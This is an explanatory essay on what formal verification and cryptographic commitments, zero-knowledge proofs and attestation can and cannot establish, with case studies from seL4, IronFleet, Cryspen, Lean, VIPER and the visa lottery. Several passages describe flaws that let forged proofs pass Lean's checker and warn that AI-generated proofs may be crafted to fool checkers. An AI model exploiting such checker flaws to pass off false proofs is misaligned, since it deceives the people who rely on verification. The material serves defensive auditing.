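Even a program with a valid proof can fail its users. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, therefore never call a program "bug-free". Their survey covers more than 30 systems that people really use, and "verified" does not mean the same thing for all of them. The proofs of seL4 cover both what the kernel does and its security. For six other systems, including CoCon, which manages the reviewing of conference papers, the survey lists only security properties. (It includes only projects that succeeded, so it cannot show how often attempts at proof fail.)

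### When the specification misstates the law

If the legislature lowers the cap from 100,000 cents to 95,000 and nobody updates the figure that the office feeds into the program, the program will overpay some households by up to 5,000 cents every month. The proof will still be valid, because the specification refers only to the cap that the program receives.

A specification can also require too little. If the benefit-cap program's specification did not require the payment to equal the claim or the cap, a program that paid every household nothing would meet it.

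Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a real omission of this kind. They examined three verified research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and one prototype, IronFleet, discarded the duplicate. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off this protection, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not cover duplicates, and they added a comment to the code saying so. A benefits office running the altered program could pay a household twice for one claim, with each payment within the cap.

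Even a specification of a few lines can go wrong. Leftpad is a small function that adds characters to the front of a text until it reaches a given length, and programmers have published proved versions in many languages. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses an article arguing that most of these versions have bugs. The problem is that "length" is ambiguous, because a computer may store one visible character as several units.

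Specifications of what a program computes usually leave out how long it takes. The Infineon chips in the YubiKey produced correct signatures, but their timing revealed the key. The National Academies warn that researchers could find a timing attack on an encryption program that has been proved correct.

A mistake in a specification often comes to light because correct code doesn't match it and the proof fails, but only if somebody runs the proof. In February 2026 a dispute broke out over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Part of libcrux implements ML-KEM, a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret key that quantum computers should not be able to break. One step in ML-KEM multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers do this rounding by adding half the divisor before dividing. When the divisor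 is 2 they should add 1, but Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) shows that the specification added 1,664, the right amount for a different step, and so turned zero into 832.

The program itself used the right number, so a full run of the proofs should have failed. But the default settings accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs. The same settings also accepted a false statement that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed these modules as fully verified.

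Symbolic Software reported these mistakes during an open dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Writing for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) had said that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. The mistakes do not quite refute him, because they did not make the running code compute wrong results. They do make the documentation less trustworthy, and Cryspen had begun to revise it. An office that receives a proof should run every part of it.

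### When the surroundings break an assumption

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in the three prototypes and found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and 11 were in the mostly unproved layer that connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the operating system.

Verdi, another of the prototypes, crashed when a request arrived in pieces, because it treated each read from a network connection as a whole request. It also separated commands by line breaks without checking whether a user's data contained any, so a user could slip in extra commands. It erased the old copy of its saved data before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps could lose both. The third prototype, Chapar, relied on the network never losing or repeating a message, but used a method of sending that allows both.

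Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, even though such systems are supposed to survive crashes. One of the crashes occurred in code generated from the proved part. When a Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of memory for function calls while preparing an update. The proof showed that the function gave the right answer, but did not cover how much memory it needed.

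But Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on their data. These are notoriously hard to implement, and the developers had proved them correct. In four widely used systems without proofs, users reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Those systems are larger and have far more users to notice faults, so we can't use the counts to calculate how much more reliable the proved systems are. The fact that the bugs were all outside the protocols is still good evidence that the proofs worked where the developers applied them.

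More recent tests show the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, recounts how a programmer set an AI agent to attack the zlib conversion that de Moura described. In 105 million runs on malformed files, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed the part that reads archive files, which had no proof. It also found a serious flaw in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, and for the largest possible n the sum wrapped round to 23. A 156-byte zip file could trigger this flaw, and the program could then write far past the end of the reserved space.

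In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software counts 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in Cryspen's libraries, nine of them in unproved code. Kobeissi reports that one of the 13 prevented the messaging app Signal from decrypting some messages. Users of a library rarely know which parts of it are proved, and an attacker needs only one flaw in the unproved parts.

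### Faulty tools and hardware

IronFleet's verification tools could report success without having checked anything. The tool that managed verification ran a prover on each file but stopped reading the prover's output after the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. The IronFleet download included files of the wrong type for the prover, which made it crash every time. Together these bugs could make the tool accept any program, including one that asserted something false.

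The kernel of a proof assistant, which checks the proofs, can have faults too. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) cite a finding that developers discovered about one critical bug a year in Rocq, but consider it very unlikely that someone writing an honest proof would hit such a bug without noticing anything odd and so "prove" something false that testing also missed.

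Someone who wants a false proof accepted could deliberately look for such a bug. In July 2026 the developers of Lean repaired a flaw that allowed a malicious program to get a proof of any statement accepted. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of an AI model, and it did not affect the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs. Six days later they repaired another flaw, which did defeat that method. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this second flaw but had an unrelated bug. Ramana Kumar, who found the second flaw in Lean, showed that one false proof could exploit both, according to a release note (Lean, 2026). Using two checkers therefore protects well against accidental errors but less well against a determined forger.

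*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows another way a proof checker can accept a bad proof. Lean can speed up a proof by running compiled code and trusting the result. For one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code and Lean's logical definition gave different answers at enormous positions, so Lean could prove both that the extracted text was empty and that it was not. Anything follows from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits, a security company, used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A reviewer could have caught this, because Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included trust in the compiler.

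Lean's developers released fixes for all of these flaws before November, when checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to an advisory on another kernel flaw, published by the computer security site Openwall (2026), such bugs now matter beyond mathematics because AI models write more and more proofs about software. A regulator that accepts a proof from a vendor's AI should assume that somebody may have tried to fool the checker, and should insist on the checker's current version, at least one other checker and a list of the proof's assumptions.

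Hardware is the last part of the trusted base, and it can fail too. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong, and Intel set aside $475 million for replacements. Since 2014, researchers have shown that a program can change neighbouring data in some memory chips just by reading the same location repeatedly. The proof of the benefit-cap program assumes that a stored number stays the same until the program changes it, but one changed bit could turn a stored cap of 100,000 cents into 1,148,576.

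### When the delivered program is not the proved one

The makers of the benefit-cap program might prove one version and then make a hurried fix before delivery, so showing which version is running takes separate evidence. Even if they change nothing, the text that people prove things about goes through a series of translations before it becomes the instructions that a processor carries out.

Monniaux and Boulmé followed this chain through CompCert, the compiler with a proof. The proof covers the steps up to a description of the instructions in the compiler's memory. Unproved code then writes the instructions out as text, which another tool turns into machine code. Most of the known bugs were in this last stage. CompCert wrote the operands of one rarely used instruction in the wrong order, and on four types of processor it sometimes compiled a memory-copying routine into wrong instructions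 without reporting an error. If the unproved code swapped "less than" with "greater than", the benefit-cap program would pay the larger amount, and the proofs of both the program and the compiler would still be valid.

CompCert's users must also trust the compiler's formal description of C and the tools that assemble and link the machine code. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, said that one reason not to combine its proof with CompCert's is that the two might rely on different descriptions of C.

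Monniaux and Boulmé recommend ordinary engineering, such as systematically testing how the compiler writes out each instruction. They think researchers have paid more attention to gaps that interest logicians, which caused none of the bugs the two of them found. Developers can also limit the risk by using only what has a proof. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), the makers of a control system for nuclear plants do this by compiling with CompCert and avoiding its unproved extensions.

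Cryspen's programmers write in Rust, and a tool called hax translates their code into F*, the language of the proofs. The computer runs the compiled Rust, but the proofs are about the F* version. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of mismatch between the two, including cases where the translation distorts details that matter for security.

### Governments that asked for proof

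The US Department of Defense published its criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book for the colour of their cover, in 1983 and revised them in 1985. The Orange Book graded systems from D, the lowest class, to A1, the highest, called "verified design". An A1 system needed the same security features as a system in the class below, B3, but much stronger evidence. Its maker had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the design, and prove, as far as the tools allowed, that the two agreed. The proof did not cover the code, which needed only tests and an informal argument that it matched the specification.

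Very few products reached A1. One was Honeywell's SCOMP. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a system meant for A1, but cancelled it in 1990, before it went on general sale, because it expected few buyers. Suppliers had little reason to aim so high, since a 1987 government policy set the much lower class C2 as the target for federal systems by 1992. Evaluations also took years, and the hardware was often out of date by the time they finished. The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book around the turn of the century. Their highest level, EAL7, still requires a formally verified design, but hardly any makers apply for it.

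Britain's Ministry of Defence went further with Interim Defence Standard 00-55, published in 1991. It required suppliers of safety-critical software to write a formal specification and justify each step from it to the code by formal proof or rigorous argument. An independent team had to check the work.

SHOLIS, the SPARK system for landing helicopters on ships, is believed to be the first project finished under these rules. Steve King, Jonathan Hammond, Rod Chapman and Andy Pryor reported on it in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000). The team generated some 9,000 verification conditions for the code and wrote about 150 proofs about the specification and design, which found faults considerably more efficiently than the best phase of testing. This is one project described by people who worked on it, but it suggests that proof was useful and that the standard failed for other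 reasons.

The ministry kept the requirement in a revised version in 1997. In 2004 it moved to a standard that requires a safety case and lets the supplier choose the evidence. The National Academies think that arguments for proof in the 1990s, some of them written into government standards, did not persuade the wider industry because nobody could quantify the benefit to weigh against the extra cost. The cost was easy to see, but the buyer of a working system cannot tell which failures the proof prevented. A ministry that wants several bidders will also hesitate to demand a skill that few of them have.

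Standards can also specify the wrong thing. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends "formal methods" for the most critical software. A chapter called *The Use of Formal Methods* imagines a company that gives the proofs to a summer intern. The company could arguably say that it had used formal methods, but the intern may have misunderstood the requirements, or the design may have changed afterwards. The chapter proposes that standards should instead require the maker to show that the design meets the safety requirements, that the source code meets the design and that the machine code matches the source code. The requirements should be public as far as possible, because neighbours of a dangerous plant may want to check them.

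### The VIPER microprocessor

A court nearly had to decide what "proof" means in a dispute over VIPER, a simple microprocessor that a Ministry of Defence research establishment designed in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised it as the first commercially available microprocessor with a proof that the chip met its specification.

The designers had described VIPER at four levels of detail, from a specification of what each instruction does down to the circuit. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, completed a machine-checked proof that the second level agreed with the first, but only part of a proof that the third agreed with the second. To compare the third level with the circuit, the designers relied mainly on simulating selected cases. Cohn warned in 1989 that a proof can only relate one description to another, and that neither a designer's intention nor a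 physical chip is a description.

Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to sell VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that the claims about the proof had misled it. The ministry denied this. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge ruled on the case. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who with two colleagues had predicted such a lawsuit in 1987, later described the differing views of what counts as a proof in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). Some specialists accepted only a complete formal derivation. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, objected that most of mathematics would then be unproved.

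Thomas was right about mathematics, but VIPER's buyers were reading an advertisement, and most would take it to mean that someone had proved every step down to the circuit, which nobody had. The ministry could have avoided the quarrel by publishing a list of the levels, with the evidence for each step between them.

### The dispute over what program proofs establish

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. In their view, a proof about a program is so long and dull that nobody will read or discuss it, and a computer's output saying that the program is verified gives little reason for confidence. They added that real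 programs change constantly and that their specifications are as complicated as the code.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, an abstract object that people can reason about with certainty, from a program running on a machine, which is a physical process. He argued that no proof can settle whether a physical process will behave as expected, because we can learn that only from experience. Ten computer scientists replied with an angry letter to the journal, objecting, among other things, that people who verify programs already know their proofs are about models.

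Fetzer's logic is sound, and Cohn said much the same about VIPER. But the same logic applies to an engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand, and nobody considers that calculation worthless. A proof about the benefit-cap program reduces one large question, whether the program pays correctly for 2^64 pairs of inputs, to several smaller ones. One of these is whether the processor compares two numbers correctly, which millions of people unintentionally test every day.

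Machine checking has overtaken part of the 1979 argument that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading and discussing it. They accept the proof of the four colour theorem although nobody has read all of it. People now scrutinise the shorter texts that a proof depends on. Mathematicians argue over definitions in Lean's library, and programmers look for flaws in one another's proof checkers and publish what they find. Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) describes this division of labour, in which a simple program checks whether a text is a valid formal proof and people judge whether the theorem means what they think it means.

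De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument about specifications has held up better. The specification of the benefit-cap program fits on one line, but seL4's takes thousands of lines. A specification of a whole benefits system, with its exemptions and transitional rules, would be as hard to read as the law and would need revision whenever the law changed.

Machine-checked proof makes the trusted base smaller, so testers can concentrate on what is left. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools, which they estimate usually amount to a few hundred lines. The tests they wrote for those parts alone detected 13 of the bugs.

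## Cryptographic evidence that the announced rule was applied

A proof that the benefit-cap program is correct does little to help a family whose housing payment is lower than expected. The proof covers every claim the program could receive, but the family wants to know what happened to its own claim and can't see how the office processed it. The office may have run a different program or entered the wrong amount. The office can't show what it did by publishing its records, because they contain other families' finances.

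The family wants evidence of what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the office applied an announced set of rules the same way in each case. On their account, the office must use one rule for every decision and fix that rule before it knows whom it will affect. Anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision, and no interested party may control any random choice. The idea comes from American constitutional law, in which due process requires general rules rather than rules made for one person. Two cryptographic tools let an office show all this while keeping the inputs, and if necessary the rule itself, secret.

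### Commitments

A commitment is a published cryptographic value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the contents from outside, a property cryptographers call hiding, and whoever sealed the envelope can't swap them later, which is called binding.

A simple commitment uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. To commit to some data m, the office picks a random 256-bit number r and publishes

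c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". To open the commitment, the office reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. If the office wanted to cheat, it would have to find different data with the same fingerprint, and nobody has ever found two inputs that share a SHA-256 fingerprint.

The random number r keeps the data hidden. A claim has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the office published H(m) alone, a neighbour whose computer tried a billion values a second could find the claim in about four seconds. With r included, the neighbour would also have to guess a 256-bit number.

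The commitment is 32 bytes long regardless of the size of the data, so an office can print a commitment to its entire program in an official gazette, which also establishes the date. Without a commitment, a corrupt tax authority could choose its targets first and then write an audit rule that selects them. If it has to commit to the rule before the tax returns arrive, it can't adjust the rule to fit the returns.

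A commitment doesn't stop the office from sealing nonsense, or from claiming to have lost r when a court asks for it. The court could punish the office and assume the worst about the contents, but by then the household may have waited years. Kroll and colleagues compare the problem to the board game Diplomacy, in which players secretly write down their moves and a game master checks that the moves are legal. A zero-knowledge proof makes the same kind of check possible without revealing the moves.

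### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) explains it to lawyers, using colouring as one method.

Suppose a prover claims to have coloured a map with only three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. To prove this without showing the colouring, the prover shuffles the three colours at random, commits separately to the colour of each country, and lets the verifier pick one border. The prover opens the commitments for the two countries it separates, and the verifier checks that their colours differ. The verifier learns nothing else, because the shuffle made the two colours random.

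They then repeat this with a new shuffle and new commitments. If the prover has no valid colouring, at least one border must be wrong in every round. On a map with 1,000 borders, each round therefore has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the lie, and the prover's chance of going undetected for 20,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion.

Computer scientists can translate any statement of the form "this program, run on this hidden data, gave this result" into a colouring problem of this kind, although the "map" may be a network that would not fit on paper. The prover can solve the resulting problem only by knowing data that make the statement true. Practical systems use faster methods based on algebra, but the prover still commits first and then answers unpredictable questions. The prover can calculate the questions by hashing its own commitments, without a person asking them,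 and this makes the questions practically impossible to steer. An office can therefore publish a single proof that anyone can check at any time.

Unlike a formal proof, a zero-knowledge proof usually covers one actual run, and it leaves a tiny chance that a false statement will be accepted.

### One household's claim

Suppose a household claims 120,000 cents when the cap is 100,000. The cap is public, but the company that wrote the program insists on keeping its code secret.

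Before the year begins, the office publishes A, a commitment to the program. When the claim arrives, the office runs the program and publishes two more commitments, B to the claim and the cap, and C to the payment. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the program committed to in A, run on the data in B, gives the payment in C. The family privately receives its 100,000 cents and the random numbers that open B and C.

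The family would probably use an app from a welfare charity to check this. The app opens B and finds the family's claim and the correct cap. If a clerk had typed 12,000 instead of 120,000, the mistake would show here. The app opens C and compares the amount with the bank transfer. It then checks the proof and confirms that A is the value the office published before the year began.

A newspaper can't open any of the commitments, but it can check every proof and confirm that all the proofs refer to the same A. The office therefore can't have used another program for any of the decisions it published. If a household sues, a court can order the office to open A and let an expert read the code.

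None of this detects the rogue line that ignores the cap when the claim is 1,234,567 cents. If the committed program contains that line, the office can truthfully prove that the program approved the full amount. To rule this out, the office must also prove that the payment in C is no higher than the cap in B. No valid proof could then exist for the rogue payment. Kroll and colleagues point out that the same technique works for any property that a second program can check. A lender, for example, could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed.

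A laptop could probably finish the proof for such a small program in about a second. Most of the work would go into checking the hashes.

### The diversity visa lottery

A random draw is harder to check than a benefit payment, because a correct program gives different results each time it runs. The US diversity visa lottery offers up to 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants, and the law requires the State Department to issue them in a strictly random order. The department received almost 15 million applications for the 2012 lottery over 30 days in autumn 2010, and posted the results on 1 May 2011. People complained that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days. The department took the results down on 5 May and voided them on 13 May. About 22,000 people had already seen that they had won.

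In *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the new program that was supposed to shuffle the applications "didn't randomize". It picked applications in the order in which the computer had stored them, so 98 per cent of the winners had applied in the first two days. The others won because the database had filled gaps on its hard drives with later applications.

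The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that managers had dropped a commercial statistics program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a new one. The contractor tested only whether the regional limits and the total number of winners were correct. Nobody involved in the testing checked the winners' application dates, though doing so would have exposed the fault.

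The department held a second draw and published the results in July. Some winners of the first draw sued, and most of them had lost in the second. The court ruled against them, partly because restoring their places would have been at least as unfair to the new winners.

The fault was accidental, but Kroll and colleagues report that some applicants already suspected the department of favouring certain people. Winners can face reprisals from people who think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States. The department therefore needs to convince both applicants and people who never applied.

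Publishing the program's code would not convince them, because the program took its random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could repeat the official run and compare the winners. The department can't publish the list of applicants either, because many of them want to keep their applications private. It could publish anonymous record numbers instead, but an insider could assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

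Kroll and colleagues propose a redesign that first replaces the stream of random numbers with a single random value, called a seed, from which the program calculates everything else. In a simple version, the program would hash the seed together with each application, and the applications with the lowest results in each region would win. Anyone who ran the program with the same seed and applications would get the same winners.

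Nobody should be able to choose the seed, so Kroll and colleagues suggest combining values from several sources. The department could commit to a secret value before applications open, then combine it with numbers from a public ceremony or from independent organisations. Suppose each contributor picks a number from 0 to 99, and the seed is the last two digits of the sum. The result is unpredictable if even one of them picks at random, as long as nobody sees the other numbers before choosing. Commitments ensure this, but the last contributor to open a commitment could work out the result first and refuse to open it, so the rules need to cover that case.

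Several sources of randomness are better than one because each has weaknesses. An employee of the association that runs multi-state lotteries in the US installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets. Drawing lots by hand can also be unfair. Statisticians found that the 1969 US draft lottery, which drew birthdays, was biased towards some months. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust it because the National Security Agency probably planted a back door in one of the institute's standards for generating random numbers.

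The department would publish a commitment to its software long before the draw, and a commitment to every application before anyone knew the seed. After the draw, it would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications with that seed, produced the announced winners.

The redesign would make it very hard to rig the draw, but it might not have prevented the failure of 2011. The department ran its new program, so it could have produced a valid proof that the faulty program chose those winners. Someone would still have had to read the code, or try a second seed and notice that the winners stayed the same. The department could avoid this weakness by proving that the winners have the lowest results under a published formula. It could not have proved this for the list it posted in May.

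The proof also doesn't show that every application came from a real person. An insider could add invented applicants and give their places to anyone. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving nobody has added entries is difficult, and refer to methods developed for electronic voting.

The lottery's future is now in doubt. The State Department stopped issuing diversity visas in December 2025, and its *Diversity Visa Issuance Updated Guidance* (2026) reports that a court order ended the pause in August. According to *Diversity Visa (DV) Lottery*, a USAHello information page for immigrants, registration for the 2027 lottery never opened.

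### Surveillance orders and trade secrets

In the United States, law enforcement agencies can obtain people's data from technology companies with a judge's order. Courts often seal these orders so that suspects do not find out, and may forbid the company to mention them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016. It also cites a complaint by federal judge Stephen Smith that courts forget to unseal orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent.

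In the system Frankle and colleagues designed, a judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, which people can add to but not alter. The judge can also post the date the seal expires, so the public knows when to ask for the document. The agency and the company post commitments to the request and the response, with zero-knowledge proofs that each is consistent with the previous step. The courts can also calculate joint statistics, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, without any court revealing its own figures. Frankle and colleagues built and tested the main components and found them fast enough for the roughly 900 federal judges.

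In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under the system that Frankle and colleagues propose, a company could have refused any request that did not match a judge's cryptographic commitment. But if an agency and a company agree to share data and post nothing, the ledger will not show it. They accept that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches real events.

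Some of the rules that govern surveillance are secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a way for the public to check that secret records comply with secret rules. The paper opens with Kafka's description of the pain of living under laws that only the rulers know. The scheme could reassure people that officials follow such laws, but people would still not know what the laws were.

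In commercial disputes, the secret usually belongs to one of the parties. Bamberger and colleagues call the choice between revealing too much and being unable to prove a claim the "verification dilemma". They describe a complaint by TargetSmart, a political data firm that showed its code and client information to a would-be investor during negotiations. TargetSmart alleged that the investor represented its main competitor and passed the information on. A confidentiality agreement only lets the injured firm sue after the harm is done, when it is difficult to prove.

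A firm that sues a competitor for stealing its customer list faces the same choice, because it may have to show the list to the competitor. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that parties could prove how similar their secrets are without revealing them. For example, both firms could commit to their customer lists and prove how many names the lists share. This seems most promising for lists, because two names either match or don't. With computer programs, the firms would first have to agree on an exact test of similarity, and the dispute is often about how to judge similarity. The court would also need evidence that each firm had committed to the list it actually used, since a thief could commit to a doctored one.

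### Proofs about machine-learning models

*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, points out that an AI company could secretly answer its customers with a smaller, cheaper model than the one it advertises. In principle, the company could commit to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and then prove that those weights produced each answer. Producing these proofs takes an enormous amount of calculation, because a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token (a word or part of a word).

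Costs have fallen quickly, as the figures below show, although the systems ran on different hardware and proved different things.

| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, from about 0.1 billion | One run of the model | About 22 seconds | Solberg (2026), in *Sable* |
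| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | The next token after 1,024 others | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Solberg |

Solberg's system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to perform it. At public prices for graphics processors, this adds about 6.4 cents to a request of 4,096 tokens. That might be acceptable for a decision about someone's benefits, but not for casual conversation. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on a single processor core.

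The proof also requires a change to the model. Ordinary models use rounded arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on what else the machine is processing, so there is no single correct output to prove. Sable uses a version of Qwen that uses only whole-number arithmetic. On a standard test text, its top-ranked next token differed from the original model's 13.7 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 81.8 per cent, compared with 83.2 for the original. A company would have to serve this slightly worse model, because the proof would not cover the original.

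Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the whole model. This leak does not matter for a model like Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret, and its proofs are only about 19 megabytes each, but by default it checks one token rather than an entire answer. Anthropic proved in Lean that the protocol is secure but only tested the programs that implement it. Most of the bugs found in other verified systems were in programs outside the proof.

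A provider can use less computation if its customers accept weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation, then opens only those along one path through the model. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds, and the customer's check takes about 12. A single check could miss cheating that occurs only elsewhere in the model. Reports signed by the chip are another substitute that requires little computation, but customers have to trust the chip's maker.

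Training is much harder to prove than a single answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, proving a challenge of 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters. At that speed, proving a trillion-token training run would take one machine about 8,000 years, so an auditor could check only a small sample.

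### Unjust rules, false data and vague laws

Zero-knowledge proofs, like any other evidence, have a trusted base, which includes the hash function, the mathematics of the proof system and the software that implements it. In 2018 a cryptographer working on Zcash, a digital currency that uses such proofs to hide payments, discovered a flaw in its proof system that would have let someone forge proofs and create counterfeit money. The developers repaired it that year and found no sign that anyone had exploited it, though the secrecy of the payments might have made counterfeiting hard to notice.

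A proof that an office applied its rule consistently does not make the rule fair. An office could commit to a rule that halves payments in one district and prove that it applied the rule to everybody. It could also prove that the rule ignores race, but Kroll and colleagues note that a postcode can indicate race. The French campaigners' main complaint about the family-benefits agency's scoring is that it discriminates against the poorest, which a proof of consistency would not address.

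The committed data may also be false. When Horizon recorded one £8,000 transfer four times at the Dalmellington branch, a zero-knowledge proof could have confirmed that the £24,000 shortfall followed from the recorded transactions. Such a proof might have harmed the subpostmaster's case, because a court could easily have mistaken it for evidence that the money was missing. In the benefits office, a family can check the data it knows about, but if a dishonest clerk invents a household, nobody is likely to check its claim. The household that splits its rent across two claims would receive two valid proofs, unless the office also proved that no household appeared twice in a month.

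The law may be too vague to commit to, because agreeing on a precise specification is often politically infeasible, as Kroll argued in a talk. If the law allows "reasonable" housing costs, someone has to turn that word into a number before the office can commit to a program. The commitment shows which number the office chose and when, but does not make that number lawful.

Some officials may be reluctant to leave such exact evidence of an interpretation that a court could later reject. They may also have better reasons to avoid a fixed rule, because a vague standard lets them help a family whose circumstances nobody foresaw. An office could still allow exceptions and commit to the reasons for each one, so that a reviewer could later count the exceptions and read the reasons. Kroll and colleagues suggest that agencies publish guidance for programmers and that lawmakers set dates for reviewing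 software. If the office then changes its program, it has to publish a new commitment, so everyone can see that something has changed.

If proofs are easy to produce, an agency might also be tempted to keep secret a rule it could have published. Tax authorities have a good reason to hide how they choose people to audit, but a benefits office has no such reason to hide how it applies a cap. It should publish the program and use commitments only for the households' data, so that a family can check whether the office followed the rule and judge whether the rule is worth challenging.

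## Evidence of which software is running

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a benefits office ran the program it announced, but producing one for a large program takes too much computation. With less computation, a chip inside the office's computer can report which software the computer has loaded. That report is useful only if someone has first shown that the file the machine runs was built from the source code that experts have read.

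### From source code to the delivered file

An outsider can check whether a delivered file was built from the published source by compiling that source and comparing the two files. With most software the files will differ even if everyone is honest, because the tools write details such as the date, folder names or the order of files on the disk into their output. To make a build reproducible, developers fix the version of every tool, replace the date with a constant and sort the files, so that anyone who starts from the same source gets the same file, bit for bit.

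If the benefit-cap program has a reproducible build, a welfare charity can compile the published source and compare the result's fingerprint with that of the delivered file. The fingerprints will differ if the maker added the rogue line to the delivered file but left it out of the source. This check could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders changed the code while a company computer was compiling it. A second build on a separate computer would not have matched the first, whereas reading the stored source would not have revealed the change. Volunteers began making the free operating system Debian reproducible in 2013, and most of its packages now are.

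### What the chip signs

Remote attestation is a signed report from a chip saying which software it has loaded. The chip keeps a register that starts at zero when the computer is switched on. Before each piece of software starts, the piece already running hashes it and updates the register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next piece))

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every piece of software loaded and on the loading order, and a malicious piece can't erase the trace it left when it was loaded.

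An outsider who wants a report sends the computer a fresh random number. The chip signs the register's value and the random number together, using a secret key that should never leave the chip. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The outsider checks the signature, confirms through a certificate from the chip's maker that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the register's value with a published list.

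Cloud servers combine this with encrypted memory in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is meant to keep out even the people who run the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that customers must still trust AMD's manufacturing, keys and firmware, and trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. It also warns that attestation shows which code was loaded but not whether the code is correct.

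The report may also come from a different machine than the one the user is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a user checked a legitimate server and then unknowingly sent encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

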